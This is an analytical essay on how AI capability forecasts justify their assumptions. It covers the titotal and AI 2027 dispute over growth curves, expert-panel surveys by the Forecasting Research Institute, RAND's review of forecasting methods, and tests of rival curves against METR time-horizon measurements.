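Nobody can yet measure an AI's success on a month-long task, and few people have measured it on messy work, so every capability forecast includes choices that the evidence doesn't settle. Forecasters usually defend these choices by citing a past trend, a causal argument, expert judgement, simplicity or a successful backcast (running the model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past).

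### What each kind of reason can establish

Data on past growth can't show whether the conditions behind it will last, or which stretch of the past to extrapolate from. titotal objected that AI 2027 started from a recent, fast doubling time. He pointed out that Moore's law had many spells of above-average growth, and argued that a forecaster should estimate the long-run rate. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that this comes close to assuming that a stable long-run rate exists, which is what the two sides disagree about.

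Causal arguments can identify what drives a quantity, but they rarely establish how strong the effect is, and they can get its direction wrong. The AI 2027 forecasters noted that developers had begun to release models sooner after training them, and counted this in favour of acceleration. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training ended, and Grok 3 one month after. titotal pointed out that the shorter delay counts against acceleration. The two models came out 23 months apart, but their developers finished the main training about 29 months apart, so a chart of release dates makes progress look about a quarter faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

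Experts can offer judgements where there is no data, but they may disagree too much to settle the question. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous mathematics problems) by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

A failed backcast shows that a model is wrong but not which part of it. AI 2027's model gave a speed-up from AI research tools of less than 1 for 2022, which would mean the tools slowed research down. titotal calculated that the original formula could give no speed-up in 2022 and a speed-up of 1.1 in 2025 only if a superhuman coder sped research up by just 1.17 times. The forecasters instead changed the formula and kept a large final speed-up. Either approach would fix the absurd result for 2022, but the two produce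 very different forecasts.

Simple models are less prone to fitting noise. titotal supports METR's choice of a plain exponential because there were only 11 data points, while he counts six parameters in a simplified version of AI 2027's accelerating curve and nine in the full version. This is a reason to describe past data with a simple curve, but it doesn't justify confidence about the future. A plain exponential is the shrinking-doublings formula with α set to zero. A forecaster who considers only the exponential is therefore as certain about α as Lifland and Jurkovic were when they fixed it at 10%.

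### Acting on a weak model

titotal, who wants strong support for a model before anyone bases life decisions on it, recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. He advises against actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong.

Lifland answers that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. His example is law school, which costs a lot upfront and pays off over a career. Someone who ignores AGI because it is speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away. He also finds "extreme uncertainty" too vague to guide anyone. It could mean that AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives a 2% chance in the next 20, or it could mean giving some weight to the expectations of people who run AI companies, which makes the chance much higher.

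His example also shows how accurate a forecast must be to inform a decision. Suppose law school takes three years and a graduate needs six more to recover the cost. The decision then depends on the chance that AGI makes the degree worthless within nine years. A correction of about two years, like the one to AI 2027's original date, hardly changes that chance, but moving the date from 2030 to 2050 does.

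Lifland and Kokotajlo also argue that modelling combined with intuition beats intuition alone. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by scoring both kinds of forecast on the same AGI questions. Lifland says that his explicit models now seem far better than his earlier estimates, but he is judging his own work. AI 2027 compares its scenario to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though no game can predict the course of a war. This is a good reason to publish a scenario, but it doesn't support the scenario's dates, because armies don't use war games to predict the year of an invasion.

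Mowshowitz takes the authors' side on this point. He says titotal is holding the forecast to the standards of physics, and that he knows of no better attempt at the same task. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, goes further. Its writer, who works on AI governance, had independently set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero in the AI 2027 code, and praises titotal's technical criticism. The post nevertheless defends acting on flawed models, for several reasons:

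- Doing nothing is also a bet, and most people react too little to AI.
- The life decisions the writer could find, such as saving less for a few years or putting off having children, are modest hedges that people can mostly reverse.
- In policy, a plan that suits every date may not exist. What is politically possible within five years differs from what is possible within decades, so a compromise plan may be poor in both cases.

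The writer concedes that false alarms could harm governance more than missed warnings, but doesn't find this obvious. Sarma and colleagues add that arguments based on one kind of error being more harmful than the other can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending if people push them far enough.

The post makes a good case for taking early dates seriously, but that case requires only a reasonable chance that AGI comes soon. It doesn't depend on the 10% shortening or any other detail of AI 2027's model, so it doesn't justify them. titotal's standard is too strict for someone who has to decide this year whether to enrol, but about right for judging whether the model supports its particular date.

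### When a number disguises a guess

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reposted 2026) that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". People tend to trust a published probability because most come from a tested method, but a probability can also be a guess.

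Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but no earlier cases resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from physical theory, but no comparable theory of AI exists. That leaves subjective judgement, which they think is too weak a basis for burdensome public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they can examine.

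They limit the argument to existential risk and say that quantitative forecasting is generally good. But the argument also applies to capability dates, and more strongly the further ahead the forecast reaches. A forecaster predicting next year's best score on a coding test can use the record of dozens of earlier models, but no such record exists for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Theory helps forecasters estimate the supply of chips and electricity, but not how much computation a transformative AI needs. Biological Anchors estimated that amount by analogy with the brain, and its central date now looks inaccurate.

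Simulations make a forecaster's assumptions look more like measurements. Thousands of runs produce a smooth curve of probabilities, but the width of that curve comes from ranges the forecaster chose.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives little support to titotal's position on life decisions. They do not object to forecasting as an academic activity, and they accept that it may help companies and other private decision-makers. They would demand justification from a government that wanted to ban open AI models because a simulation predicted AGI in 2028, but not from a student choosing a course.

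### Panels that state no growth model

A forecaster can avoid defending a growth curve by asking a panel to predict dates. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. To count as AGI, a commercially available AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical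 occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

Quoting "AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition. Someone who held all the median expert views would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and at 50% only by the late 2050s.

Panellists still assume some rate of growth, and their answers partly reveal it. In the same survey, they forecast the best 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours, and the year in which it would reach eight hours. The doubling times below follow from the median answers, assuming the horizon reaches eight hours in the middle of the year named.

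| Group | Horizon at end of 2026 | Reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 89 months |

The expert medians imply that the trend continues at about its long-run pace until December and then slows to roughly a fifth of that pace. A modeller who assumed such a sharp slowdown would have to explain what causes it. The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single panellist expected the slowdown, but anyone who quotes both medians repeats the assumption.

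*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three surveys. These explanations show that experts can agree on a number while making opposite assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some panellists attributed high company valuations and rapid data-centre construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue enormously.

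The panel has also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The test had only 15 problems, so that score means five correct answers, and an AI with a true success rate of 14% would do as well by luck about one time in 20. But the same error keeps recurring. The Forecasting Research Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. In the 2026 survey, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had even closed, nearly the median expert's figure for December. (Naam puts that model's horizon at about four hours.)

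Low forecasts for benchmarks weaken the case for trusting the panel's expectation of a slowdown. They don't prove that 2050 is too late, because the AGI question covers every desk job and the benchmarks cover only a few skills.

Wording also affects survey results. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median year of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report, and the post *Introducing LEAP*, after an error about the framing of one question. The institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would later choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress, which is different from asking how likely each is. A panellist who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 25%, even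 if they see no chance that a majority will choose it.

### Practices that expose selective assumptions

RAND's review finds that no forecasting method has been properly tested. The dates forecast for AGI haven't arrived, so nobody can score the forecasts, and accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Independent researchers haven't systematically replicated the compute models, and modest changes to a parameter can move those models' dates by decades. Sarma and colleagues are somewhat reassured that surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, though they also warn of shared blind spots. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because survey respondents and market traders can read the same charts that the modellers use.

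Outsiders could rerun AI 2027's code, which makes it a partial exception to the lack of replication. titotal and Mowshowitz, who disagree about much else, both think nearly every parameter should carry uncertainty. Cotra and METR published results under alternative assumptions, and Hadshar did the same with Cotra's model. Lifland added a range for the 10% shortening only after publication.

Forecasters also need to vary assumptions together. The required horizon matters a lot if the doubling time is constant, but someone who tested it only on AI 2027's accelerating curve would wrongly conclude that it hardly matters.

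Publishing rival curves guards against selective assumptions, and both titotal and the AI 2027 forecasters did so. In its review, RAND calls for more models with different structures, and for a public comparison of the values that leading models use.

Rival curves are more useful if forecasters test them on AI models that were not used to fit them. Epoch AI did this when it compared straight and bent trend lines. Claude Mythos Preview allows a rough test of curves from 2025. The test uses early May 2026, when METR published its result, as the model's date and leaves out any extra speed-up from AI research.

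| Curve from 2025 | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's trend, doubling every 204 days | 1.1 hours |
| titotal's quadexp | 1.4 hours |
| AI 2027, doubling every 4.5 months | 2.2 hours |
| titotal's fit with shrinking doublings | 2.5 hours |
| AI 2027, each doubling 10% shorter | 2.9 hours |
| METR's measurement | 3.1 hours |

All five predictions were too low, and AI 2027's accelerating curve came closest. But the last three are within METR's usual error of a factor of two, one of those three has a constant doubling time, and METR had changed its task set in the meantime. The result is evidence against the slow curves, but it is weak evidence on whether doubling times are getting shorter.

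Forecasters can avoid explaining away such results by writing down beforehand what would change their minds. For the start of 2027, titotal's accelerating curve predicts an 80% horizon of 15 hours and his quadexp predicts 4.2 hours. A forecaster might give the two curves equal weight and expect measurements to scatter around the true curve with a standard deviation of about one doubling. A result of 4.2 hours should then cut the weight on the accelerating curve from 50% to about 16%, while a result near 8 hours should leave it unchanged.

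Few forecasters have committed in advance to a particular response to new evidence. The AI Futures Project promises in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to revise its forecasts regularly as evidence comes in, but that promise doesn't commit it to a particular response. The Forecasting Research Institute asks questions about what will happen by set dates, so it can score its panellists and see what the most accurate ones believe about longer-term questions. RAND's review recommends forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away for the same purpose.

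The review also suggests events that should make anyone who expects late dates reconsider, such as AI completing multi-week software projects alone or automating more than half of AI research. It advises against tying automatic policy responses to these events, because people argue about what a milestone means once AI has passed it. This caution is sensible for governments, but a forecaster who only records a probability and can revise it later risks much less by adopting a firm rule.
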